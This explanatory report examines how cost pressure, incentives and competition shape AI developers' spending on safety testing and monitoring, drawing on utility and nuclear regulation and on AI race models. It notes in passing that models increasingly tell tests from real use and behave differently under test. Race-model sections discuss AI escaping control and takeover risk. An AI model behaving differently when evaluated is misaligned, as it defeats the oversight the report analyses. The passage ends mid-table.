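# How cost pressure affects safety testing and monitoring at AI developers and providers

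## Who does safety testing and monitoring, and who pays for it

AI companies use safety testing and monitoring to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. Safety testing means finding out what a model can and will do before the company releases it, or before its own staff use it widely. Monitoring means watching the model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions while it runs, to detect harm and stop it. Both require money, staff and compute, which is the capacity of the specialised chips on which companies train, test and run models. Companies could use the same chips to train a better model or serve a paying customer. Cost pressure is any incentive to spend less on testing and monitoring, and it can come from rivals, investors or a shortage of chips.

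When a company saves money on safety, other people bear some of the resulting harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes this as a typical market failure. When someone uses a model to make intimate images of a person without consent, for instance, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm. A developer that weighs only its own costs and revenues will therefore tend to spend less on prevention than the public would want.

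### One model, from training to customer

The developer of a general-purpose model first collects and cleans data, and may remove dangerous material, such as instructions for growing a pathogen. In pre-training, the model then learns general patterns from the data. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples and rewards for good answers. Developers typically alternate between training and testing at this stage until the results meet their specification, so testing happens throughout the work rather than only at the end.

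Capability tests measure whether the model could do something dangerous, such as planning a cyberattack. Misuse tests measure whether a user could get the product to help with such a task despite its safeguards. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring that a developer can rerun on each new version.

Red-teaming is less standardised. People or automated systems try to provoke harmful behaviour from the model and change their approach based on how it responds. Bengio and colleagues report that the make-up of the team, the number of rounds and the tools available affect what a red team finds, and they warn that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low. This makes red-teaming an easy place to save money, because a developer that cuts the rounds from ten to three may get a shorter list of problems, which looks like evidence of a safer model.

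Outsiders may then run their own tests. Some work for government institutes, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes as spreading to more countries, and others work for independent firms or universities. They usually see less of the model than the developer's staff do, but they can notice things that insiders miss. In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed a prospectus for a public sale of its shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the company will accept evaluators embedded on its premises without waiting for rivals to do the same, but would take other steps to slow development only together with the whole industry.

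A developer's staff may use a model well before any customer does. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything they offer to the public. Some of these systems work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision. An agent with access to the company's code and chips can do damage inside the company, so the developer needs to monitor its actions from the first day of internal use. Tests run just before public release come too late to prevent damage during that period.

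For the public product, the developer adds further components around the model. These often include a classifier, a small model or other component that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless so that the system can block the harmful ones. The developer may also open access in stages, check who its users are and close the accounts of those who break the rules. When something still goes wrong, staff have to find the cause, limit the damage, fix the system and, where the law requires it, report the incident.

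Monitoring after release is essential even when testing is thorough, because no set of tests covers every use that customers will find. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently during tests. A company that cuts monitoring because the tests went well is relying on results that may not hold in real use.

### Three kinds of company

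Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models. Customers pay to use them through a monthly subscription or by the token, the small unit of text or code that a model reads and writes (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Only the developer can do certain safety tasks, such as filtering the training data, testing unfinished versions, monitoring the agents at work inside the company and deciding to hold back a release.

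Compute providers, which rent out data centres and chips, have narrower safety tasks: knowing who their customers are, keeping the machines secure, and cutting off customers who use them dangerously. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how a developer divides its chips, cites earlier work reporting that cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one to answer users' requests, which is called inference. It is much harder to tell from outside whether a training job serves safety research or the next product.

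Deployment providers serve a model to customers, whether or not they trained it. Customers pay them for answers, and they see the live traffic, so filtering, account checks and the first response to an incident naturally fall to them. How much of this they do themselves depends on where the model runs. If a firm builds a customer-service chatbot on a developer's online service, every request passes through the developer's systems, where the developer can filter it. The developer has no such access when a firm downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may copy, and runs it on rented chips, so there may be no filter unless the firm pays for one.

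One company can fill several of these roles. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell computing power to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with it. It can also be unclear who is responsible for safety. Bengio and colleagues write that policymakers still have to settle which company in the chain is best placed to reduce which risk, and they find that the companies share little information with one another. Each company can therefore assume that another has paid for a safety check.

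### Money, compute and calendar time

Safety work requires money for testers' wages, outside contracts and chips. For a large developer, money may be the least scarce resource this work needs. Anthropic had the third-largest cash reserves of any non-bank company at the end of June 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026).

Anthropic was also short of compute in the same months. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes the company as working in a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". More money would not quickly end the shortage, because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and pays more per unit for chips at short notice. Some of its largest contracts also require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the chips. Since the developer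 has already paid for the chips, using them for a safety test means giving up the chance to serve a customer or run another experiment.

Gan writes this down as a simple constraint. If *x* is the share of compute for capability research, *s* the share for safety research and *i* the share for customers, then

*x* + *s* + *i* = 1,

and every point added to *s* has to come out of *x* or *i*. Taking it from customers costs revenue now. Taking it from capability research costs time, because the next model arrives later. In Gan's baseline the speed of research rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so that a developer which halves its research share still works at about 71 percent of its former pace. Cutting the share from 50 to 45 percent would slow research by about 5 percent. The square root is an assumption of the model, and a different one would give a different price for safety.

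Time for testing is scarce because delaying a release can lose revenue. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and delays a new model by two weeks. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus figure reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That is about $90 million a day, most of which would keep coming in during the delay because the older models stay on sale. But if the new model would have raised revenue by only 5 percent, the delay would lose about $63 million, more than 300 times the cost of the test. Losing customers to competitors would add to that loss, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a developer that delays for further testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals.

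This calculation holds only when testing is the last step before a model's release. Testers who get access early, while engineers are still finishing the product, may cause no delay. Developers also sometimes accept delays. The Indian Express also reports that Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

### One-off costs and costs per request

Testing a model before release costs roughly the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million use it, but a filter on live traffic has to run on every request, so its total cost grows with use. If *F* is the one-off cost of testing, *c* the cost of monitoring one request and *n* the number of requests, the total cost is *F* + *cn*, and the cost per request is *F*/*n* + *c*. As *n* grows, the testing cost per request approaches zero, while the monitoring cost per request stays the same.

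As a hypothetical example, if testing costs $5 million and monitoring costs 0.02 cents per request, the two cost the same at 25 billion requests. At one billion requests, monitoring costs only $200,000, while at 100 billion it costs $20 million, four times as much as testing. A developer with a huge customer base therefore has the most to gain from cheaper monitoring, while the main burden for a small host with little traffic is any testing it has to do itself.

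Real costs don't follow the formula exactly. A developer must repeat many tests for each new version, someone has to build a classifier before it can filter anything, and people have to review some of what it flags.

| Activity | Who usually does it | What makes the cost grow |
|---|---|---|
| Capability and misuse tests | Frontier developer | Number of model versions and of risks to cover |
| Red-teaming | Frontier developer, often with outside experts | Rounds of attack and hours of expert work |
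| Outside evaluation | Government institutes, independent firms, universities | Depth of the tests and of the access they need |
| Watching agents inside the company | Frontier developer | Number of agents and length of their tasks |
| Filtering live traffic | Deployment provider, or the developer behind it | Number and length of requests |
| Responding to incidents | Deployment provider and developer, at times the compute provider | Number and severity of incidents |

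### Three kinds of rule

Governments can try to protect safety testing and monitoring from cost pressure by regulating inputs, outputs or processes. An input rule sets what a company must spend or supply. For example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a minimum share of compute for safety research. An output rule sets the required result, such as keeping risk under the monthly ceiling in the same group's proposals, which Gan summarises. A process rule requires a company to plan, document and follow procedures, but does not set spending or results.

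Existing rules for frontier developers tend to focus on process. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI guides companies through risk assessment, evaluation and documentation. Aviation and nuclear power use numerical limits on risk, but Bengio and colleagues find that AI developers' safety frameworks typically lack them.

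### What outsiders can see of the spending

Developers seldom publish what they spend on safety as a separate figure. Anthropic's prospectus, among the fullest accounts from any developer, groups its main costs under serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Tom's Hardware adds that the company does not disclose how it decides the split of compute between training, research and serving. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, has divided the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research compute, inference compute, staff and other costs. This breakdown also has no separate category for safety. Test runs presumably count as research compute, classifiers as inference and red-teamers as staff.

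Even AI companies' research budgets are largely opaque. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training of released models took up about 10 percent of this spending at OpenAI, 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, models that were never released and other research work. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether safety tests make up a large or a tiny part of that remainder. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI lists compute and the effects of models after release among the largest gaps in disclosure.

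A developer willing to publish a figure would still have to decide what counts as safety work. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may both prevent harm and increase subscription sales. Gan acknowledges that legitimate safety research can advance capability.

Most claims about safety spending therefore rest on weaker evidence. Current and former staff can describe what happened to their own team, but rarely know the whole budget. Companies choose which figures to disclose. Economists use assumptions where data are missing. For example, the 5 percent of compute that goes to safety research in Gan's baseline is not based on any developer's accounts.

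## Why rewards for efficiency can draw effort away from safety

Investors and customers can see what a model costs and when it comes out, but they cannot easily see how carefully the developer tested it. Economists have studied this imbalance in schools, factories and electricity networks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants several things from one worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay expected teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, a factory worker paid per piece may make more pieces of lower quality, or take poor care of the machine.

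### Dividing effort between efficiency and safety

A simple version of the model fits a whole firm. The firm puts effort *e*₁ into cutting costs or working faster and effort *e*₂ into safety. It gains *b*₁ for each unit of *e*₁ and *b*₂ for each unit of *e*₂. The reward for safety, *b*₂, covers everything that makes safety worthwhile to the firm, including customers' trust, fewer lawsuits and the professional pride of its staff. The cost of the effort is

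½(*e*₁² + *e*₂²) + *g*·*e*₁·*e*₂.

The squares mean that each further unit of effort costs more than the one before. The number *g* describes how work on one activity changes the cost of the other. If *g* is positive, that cost rises, for example because both activities need the same engineers or chips.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker increases each kind of effort until the reward for one more unit equals its cost. Here that gives two conditions:

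*b*₁ = *e*₁ + *g*·*e*₂

*b*₂ = *e*₂ + *g*·*e*₁

Rearranging the condition for *b*₁ gives *e*₁ = *b*₁ − *g*·*e*₂. Substituting this into the condition for *b*₂ gives *b*₂ = *e*₂ + *g*·*b*₁ − *g*²·*e*₂, and therefore

*e*₂ = (*b*₂ − *g*·*b*₁) / (1 − *g*²).

The formula holds when *g* lies between −1 and 1 and neither effort falls below zero. When *g* is positive, a higher reward for efficiency reduces safety effort, even if the reward for safety stays the same.

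Suppose that *g* is 0.5 and *b*₂ is 0.6. When *b*₁ is 1.0, safety effort is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.75, or 0.133. When *b*₁ rises to 1.2, it is (0.6 − 0.6)/0.75, which is zero. A 20 percent increase in the reward for efficiency has ended all work on safety. The effect depends on the value of *g*:

| Value of *g* | Safety effort when *b*₁ = 1.0 | Safety effort when *b*₁ = 1.2 | Efficiency effort when *b*₁ = 1.0 | Efficiency effort when *b*₁ = 1.2 |
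|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 0 | 0.933 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| −0.5 | 1.467 | 1.6 | 1.733 | 2.0 |

When *g* is zero, a stronger incentive for efficiency doesn't reduce effort on safety. An AI developer might come close to this if its testing team had its own staff and chips. When *g* is negative, the two activities help each other, so the incentive raises effort on both. For instance, a log of everything an AI agent does can help engineers find wasteful steps and a safety team find dangerous ones. A developer probably has activities of all three kinds, so a single value of *g* for the whole company would hide the differences between them.

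Under the formula, if *b*₁ rises, *b*₂ must rise by *g* times as much to keep safety effort where it was. In the example, an increase of 0.2 in *b*₁ requires an increase of 0.1 in *b*₂. Raising *b*₂ is hard when nobody can measure safety well enough to reward it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest weakening the reward for the competing task instead. They point out that people who hire a builder to remodel their home rarely offer a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder who rushed for the bonus might neglect courtesy, advice and attention to detail, which the contract cannot measure. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily, and their contracts often do reward punctuality. In the model, a fixed wage is best when the unmeasured work is essential and every hour spent on one task reduces the time left for the other by an hour. By the same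 logic, a developer that cannot judge the quality of its safety tests should be wary of paying the team that runs them a bonus for meeting a release date.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The employer can then strongly reward the measurable work without pulling anyone away from the other tasks. But dividing the work does not help much if the two people still compete for the same chips.

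Effort and spending are different in this model. If engineers halve the cost of running the same classifier, the safety budget falls but users are as safe as before. Savings are harmful when the firm makes them by checking less.

### Price caps and cost reimbursement

Regulated utilities face the same problem in practice, because regulators decide how much of each saving the utility keeps. Under a price cap, the regulator fixes what the firm may charge for some years. Suppose an electricity company under a cap spends $5 million a year trimming trees near its lines. If it cuts that to $3 million, its profit rises by $2 million a year until the next price review. The lines may not fail until several years later, and customers who then lose power may blame the weather.

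Malla's *The Effects of Quality Standards on Electricity Service Reliability*, a student paper from Illinois State University, notes that a simple price cap rewards a firm for cutting costs even when it does so by reducing quality. *Quality of Supply in Energy Regulation* (Growitsch, Jamasb and colleagues, 2009) reports that European regulators began to regulate quality because incentive regulation, which includes price caps, encouraged firms to cut maintenance too much and invest too little in networks.

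The economist Michael Spence showed in 1975 that a fixed price can cause this problem even when customers see quality perfectly. Because the firm cannot charge existing customers more for an improvement, it ignores their benefit and counts only the profit from extra sales. Suppose an improvement costs $600, is worth $1 to each of 1,000 existing customers and attracts ten new ones who each bring in $20 of profit. The existing customers would gain $1,000, but the firm would earn only $200 and lose $400 overall, so it does not make the improvement. If customers cannot see the improvement before they buy, it attracts no new ones, and the firm has even less reason to make it.

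Cost reimbursement weakens the incentive to cut costs. If the company saves $2 million on tree trimming and the regulator lowers its permitted revenue by $2 million, the company gains nothing. In the multitask model, *b*₁ is then close to zero. Cost-plus contracts repay a supplier's costs and add a margin. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole which found that buyers use these contracts partly because they are concerned about quality.

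The drawback of reimbursement is waste, because a company that recovers its costs has little reason to control them. The advocacy group American Economic Liberties Project, in *Adopt Sticks-and-Carrots Performance-Based Utility Regulation*, argues that tying profit to spending leads utilities to take on expensive projects and contain costs poorly. Reimbursement can also fail to protect the right spending. Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* explains that, under the traditional US rules, utilities earn profit on capital investments but not on operating expenses such as tree trimming. A utility therefore has more reason to build a new line than to maintain an old one. If a government reimbursed AI developers for safety hardware on similar terms, they might buy more chips for testing without hiring more people who know what to test.

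Many schemes mix the two approaches. Cambini, Fumagalli and Rondi (2016) describe an Italian example in *Incentives to Quality and Investment*. Between 2004 and 2007, the regulator required electricity distributors to cut operating spending by 3.5 percent a year, while customers paid for depreciation and the cost of capital directly. The pressure to save therefore fell on operating spending, which includes maintenance.

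### Token prices and subscriptions

An AI company that charges a fixed price has a similar incentive, although no regulator has set the price. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee however much the company spends on checking their requests. Suppose the fee is $20 and the company spends $12 on serving each subscriber, including 40 cents on monitoring. Halving the monitoring budget raises the monthly profit per subscriber from $8.00 to $8.20. With ten million subscribers, the company would make an extra $2 million a month, and few subscribers would notice the change. Charging per token creates much the same incentive, because the company earns the same amount for an answer whether or not a classifier has checked it.

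The comparison with a price cap is imperfect, and some of the differences benefit the AI company's customers. A company that sets its own prices can raise them to pay for better monitoring, or charge a bank more for a closely monitored service. An AI customer can often switch to another model, whereas a household usually cannot choose another local electricity network. Brown and Sappington (2023) note that intense competition can force suppliers to offer high quality at prices close to cost. But that pressure works best on problems customers notice, such as wrong answers or slow service, and competition between developers may also leave less time for tests.

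An AI company may also have other business to protect. Weisman (2002) argues that price regulation may weaken a firm's incentive to invest in quality, but that this effect may be smaller if the firm also sells in related, competitive markets. Similarly, a developer with both subscribers and large business clients might keep monitoring the subscribers carefully because a scandal involving them could lead the business clients to end their contracts.

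The AI case is also worse than the utility's because misused models often harm people who are not the provider's customers. Even a perfectly informed customer could therefore prefer a cheaper, less safe service, and the victims may never learn which model was involved. A power cut, by contrast, mainly hurts the utility's own customers, who know that it has happened and can complain.

### Evidence from electricity and telephone networks

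The theory predicts that utilities will neglect quality when they can keep their savings, unless something else rewards quality. The US evidence fits the exception better than the main prediction. A 2010 study by Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka compared US electricity distributors with and without quality regulation. According to Cambini, Fumagalli and Rondi, it concluded that firms with quality standards could save money without harming quality. The study also found that higher maintenance spending shortened outages, so a cost-saving rule could plausibly reduce quality by leading utilities to cut maintenance.

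Cambini and colleagues found similar evidence in Italy, using data from 2004 to 2009 on 115 local units of Enel Distribuzione, which delivered about 86 percent of the country's distributed electricity. Both investment in equipment and operating spending affected how long the average customer was without power.

Malla's figures, from 62 US utilities in 19 states between 1998 and 2011, give an idea of how large the effect of quality standards is. Some utilities faced standards backed by penalties or, less often, rewards. Their customers lost power for an average of 107.6 minutes a year, about 25 percent less than the 143.6 minutes at utilities without such standards.

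Most of that gap disappeared once Malla accounted for other differences, such as how densely customers lived and how much of the network ran underground. The estimated effect of standards on the length of outages was then a little under 4 percent, and their effect on the number of outages was not statistically significant. The utilities with standards also spent more per customer on operations and maintenance, which may be how they achieved the improvement. Even the 4 percent is uncertain, because regulators may have introduced standards in places that already differed in ways the data do not capture. The comparison concerns the reward for quality, *b*₂, and does not compare price caps with cost reimbursement, so it cannot show how much the caps themselves reduce quality.

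Evidence on incentive regulation itself is more mixed. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (2009) reported that Ontario's electricity had become less reliable after ten years of incentive regulation. A decline over time in one place could also have other causes, such as ageing equipment or worse storms.

Ai, Martinez and Sappington (2004), in *Incentive Regulation and Telecommunications Service Quality*, examined US telephone companies from 1991 to 2002. They found that companies under incentive regulation installed new lines faster, received fewer reports of trouble and had more satisfied customers, but kept fewer of their installation appointments and took longer to resolve reported problems. This is roughly what the multitask model predicts if *g* differs from task to task. A more reliable line pleases the customer and also saves the company repair visits,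 while a quick repair requires technicians the company could otherwise do without. This explanation is an inference from the pattern, which could also arise if customers cared more about some parts of the service than others.

### Nuclear plants under market prices

US nuclear power is a harder test, because cutting maintenance could endanger the public. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers, which sold electricity at market prices. Unlike the utilities, which had largely recovered their costs from customers, the new owners kept what they saved, and some policymakers feared that they would ignore safety.

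Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not. National trends affect both groups, so the comparison removes them. Hausman looked at unplanned power changes that point to a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator and workers' exposure to radiation. All of these fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, although the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Earlier research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that generation at the sold reactors rose by 10 percentage points after the sales, which one might expect to cause more incidents.

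The evidence that safety improved is weaker than the evidence that it did not decline. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as errors in data and method, and found much smaller effects. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect of the sales was no longer statistically significant. Hausman responded in the same journal. Even in Lei and Tsai's results, market incentives did not cause the measurable harm critics had feared.

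### When an accident costs the firm money

The two industries may differ because an outage costs the company responsible more in one than in the other. At a distribution network without quality standards, Malla's average customer lost power for 143.6 minutes a year, less than 0.03 percent of the time, so the company lost very little in sales. Trimming more trees to prevent those outages could easily cost more than it earned.

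A nuclear reactor's owner loses a lot of money when a safety incident shuts the plant down. Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run, and in competitive markets they historically earned large operating profits whenever they were producing. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour. Each day offline costs the owner $720,000, so a three-week shutdown costs about $15 million before any repairs. Hausman suggests that the risk of such losses led the new owners to improve management and maintenance, while the old utilities had less to lose because customers paid their costs.

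In the multitask model, the sale of a reactor raised both rewards. If *b*₁ rises from 1.0 to 1.2 and *b*₂ from 0.6 to 0.9, safety effort increases from 0.133 to 0.4, even with *g* at 0.5. Alternatively, *g* may have been negative, because the maintenance that keeps a reactor running also prevents malfunctions. The safety record is consistent with both explanations, but they have different consequences for policy. If *g* is negative, pressure for efficiency improves safety by itself. If the higher *b*₂ caused the improvement, safety depends on keeping accidents expensive for the owner.

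Hausman's caveats support the second reading. The explanation relies on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, and Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules. It might also fail at a plant close to permanent closure, where the owner has few future profits to protect and may skip repairs. An AI developer resembles the reactor owner when a safety failure would stop its sales, either because customers would leave or an authority could take the model offline. A developer running out of money has less to lose and may behave more like the owner of the closing plant.

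The nuclear studies could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, so they used smaller incidents as a proxy, on the assumption that plants with fewer incidents are also less likely to suffer a disaster. That assumption matters because owners have limited liability. If an accident would cause $100 billion of damage and the owner could lose at most $10 billion, the owner has reason to count only a tenth of the harm.

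A firm may therefore work hard to prevent failures that interrupt its income and neglect rarer ones that would mostly hurt other people. The multitask problem then appears within safety work itself. An AI developer that loses customers whenever its chatbot says something offensive might move testers to that problem from checking whether the model could help someone make a weapon. It would then have fewer visible incidents, even as the risk of the model contributing to a serious attack grew.

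## When competition between developers lowers or raises safety investment

Competition can increase the rewards for both speed and safety. Developers have a reason to skip tests if the first company to release a powerful model wins most of the market, but they have a reason to test more if customers leave a company after an accident. Economic models of AI competition produce different results mainly because their assumptions differ about who suffers the harm and how much the winner gains.

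### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI, which it assumes would be powerful enough to transform the world. In the model, each team wants to finish first and will cut its safety precautions if it has to.

In a simple two-team example, each team has a skill level *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the higher *c* − *s* finishes first, and its *s* is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a safe win by its rival at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, a safe win by the rival is as bad as a disaster.

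Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead in skill by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*, and would then expect a payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The leader therefore stays in front only if

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, or *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without prompting its rival to overtake, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the maximum rises to 0.4. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can choose full safety, because the rival no longer minds losing enough to risk overtaking.

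Adding teams usually narrows the lead. If skill is random and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the gap between the best two teams averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five. When enmity is 1, going from two teams to five also halves average safety. *Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

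The paper also finds that the danger rises when teams know more about each other. In the two-team example with enmity of 1, both teams choose safety of 0.5 if neither knows its own skill or its rival's. A team that cut its safety to 0.4 would raise its chance of winning from 50 to about 60 percent, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. When each team knows both skill levels, average safety falls to a third, because a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions sharply. Publishing the results of capability tests could therefore intensify a race, even if it helps the public to judge the risk. The example does not cover publishing what each team does about safety, which might have a different effect.

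### Why cheaper compute may not buy more safety

A company short of chips might be expected to test more once chips become cheaper. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines this with a model in which companies divide their spending between safety and performance. Safety spending lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance determines how well a company competes. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same work, uses "safety tax" to mean the performance a company gives up by spending on safety.

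Cheaper compute lets a company buy more safety and more performance, but its rivals can do the same. Jensen and colleagues find that when companies are in equal positions, a higher price for compute promotes safety only if extra resources increase performance faster than they increase safety. In that case, by the same reasoning, cheaper compute would make a disaster more likely.

For example, suppose the price of chips halves and every company uses twice as much compute for both capability and safety. If this doubles the models' ability to do harm but makes the safeguards only 1.4 times as effective, the safeguards are 30 percent weaker relative to the danger, and each model is less safe even though its developer doubled the compute it uses for safety. Jensen and colleagues derived their results by calculating how companies would behave under different assumptions. Their calculations don't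 establish whether capability or safety actually improves faster with compute, which is an empirical question.

### Shared risk and the prize for arriving first

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much faster rival developers would go than under a common limit. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, an AI could fail catastrophically or escape human control. The danger rises with AI capability and the pace of progress, and falls as safety researchers learn more.

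Each of the three developers in the baseline uses 5 percent of its compute for safety research and chooses how much of the rest to devote to capability research. Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to each dangerous model. The result therefore concerns the time available for safety work rather than the size of its budget.

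In the model, developers that race spend 50 percent of their compute on capability research and complete the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all of them to maximise their joint payoff, that share would be only 0.06 percent, the period would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 percent. Developers could still finish with such a small share because compute doubles every six months in the model.

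A catastrophe at any of the three developers would destroy the future earnings of all of them, so even a selfish developer has some reason to slow down. But such a developer ignores the other two's losses, which Gan calls the hazard externality. It also wants to arrive earlier to improve its chance of winning the commercial prize, which Gan calls the contest.

To see how large the two forces are, let *V* be the fall in cumulative hazard when all developers take one month longer. Cumulative hazard is the monthly risk added up over the whole period. If only one of *N* developers slows down, hazard falls by just *V*/*N*. The delay also costs that developer *r*, because later profits are worth less, and *κπ*(*N* − 1)/*N* in lost chances of winning the prize. Here *κ* measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and *π* is the prize's share of what the companies stand to gain in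 total. The developer accepts the delay if

*V*/*N* ≥ *r* + *κπ*(*N* − 1)/*N*, or *V* ≥ *Nr* + *κπ*(*N* − 1).

Gan uses three developers, *r* of 0.25 percent a month, *κ* of 7.5 percent a month and *π* of 0.5. With these values, a racing developer accepts a month's delay only if *V* is at least 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent. At the racing pace, a delay of that value would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. If the three developers decided together, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction in hazard of just 0.25 percent, because one of them would win the prize in any case.

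The share of the extra risk due to the contest depends on whether developers count the harm their speed causes each other. If they ignore each other's losses, stopping the prize from rewarding speed cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If they already count the full harm, the chance is 33 percent with the contest, and removing the contest closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The contest has a larger effect in the first case because ignoring two-thirds of the harm triples the effect of every private gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize.

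| Result in Gan's model | 75 percent risk assumed | 25 percent risk assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe under the common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Share of the gap closed by removing the contest, if developers still ignore others' losses | 91% | 69% |
| Share closed by removing the contest, if developers already count all the harm | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two shares | 65% | 44% |

When the danger is moderate, the hazard externality (the risk developers impose on others) explains more of the gap in safety investment, on average, than competition between developers does. Reducing the reward for speed would therefore help less than it would if the danger were extreme.

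These inputs are scenario judgments, not estimates. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The 25 percent is a forecasting group's judgment of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100, while surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research and then chose the strength of the contest to produce that share, so the model cannot show that real developers are racing at that speed. If the assumed risk is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest can produce that share. Gan also leaves out customer revenue during the takeoff period.

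In Gan's model, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, more rivals can make the race more dangerous. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two developers and 81 percent with four, assuming that the total hazard for a given research share is the same however many developers there are. If each new developer instead adds its own danger, research shares can fall as the number of developers grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

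One company's restraint also achieves much less than a rule for all of them. If one of the three adopts the very low common share, the others reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of the one under the common rule. In the model, the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence doesn't slow the race either, because it sets no limit on speed.

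### When buyers pay for accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies harm that falls on the companies that buy a model. For example, several travel agencies might use the same provider's model in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine, so it has a direct reason to prevent such accidents.

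In Tsoy's model, the provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each buyer then negotiates a fee, adds safety training with its own data and decides how much to sell. The buyer's cost per sale is

*a* + *b*/*D*^*β*,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of accidents with little safety training, *D* is the effective amount of safety data and *β* is how quickly accidents fall as data grow. Buyers add data until the next example costs as much as the profit it brings.

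A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs, which lets the agency sell more bookings, some of them taken from rivals. The industry as a whole gains nothing from bookings that only move between agencies, so competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit with the provider. The chance to take business from rivals encourages safety here, whereas in Gan's race it encourages speed.

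More competition does not always make the models safer, though. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to buyers whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), with *β* equal to 1. It assumes that buyers still do some of their own safety training, and is scaled so that the level two competing buyers choose equals 100.

| Number of competing buyers | Safety level they choose | Level that maximises industry profit | Level that maximises market welfare |
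|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |

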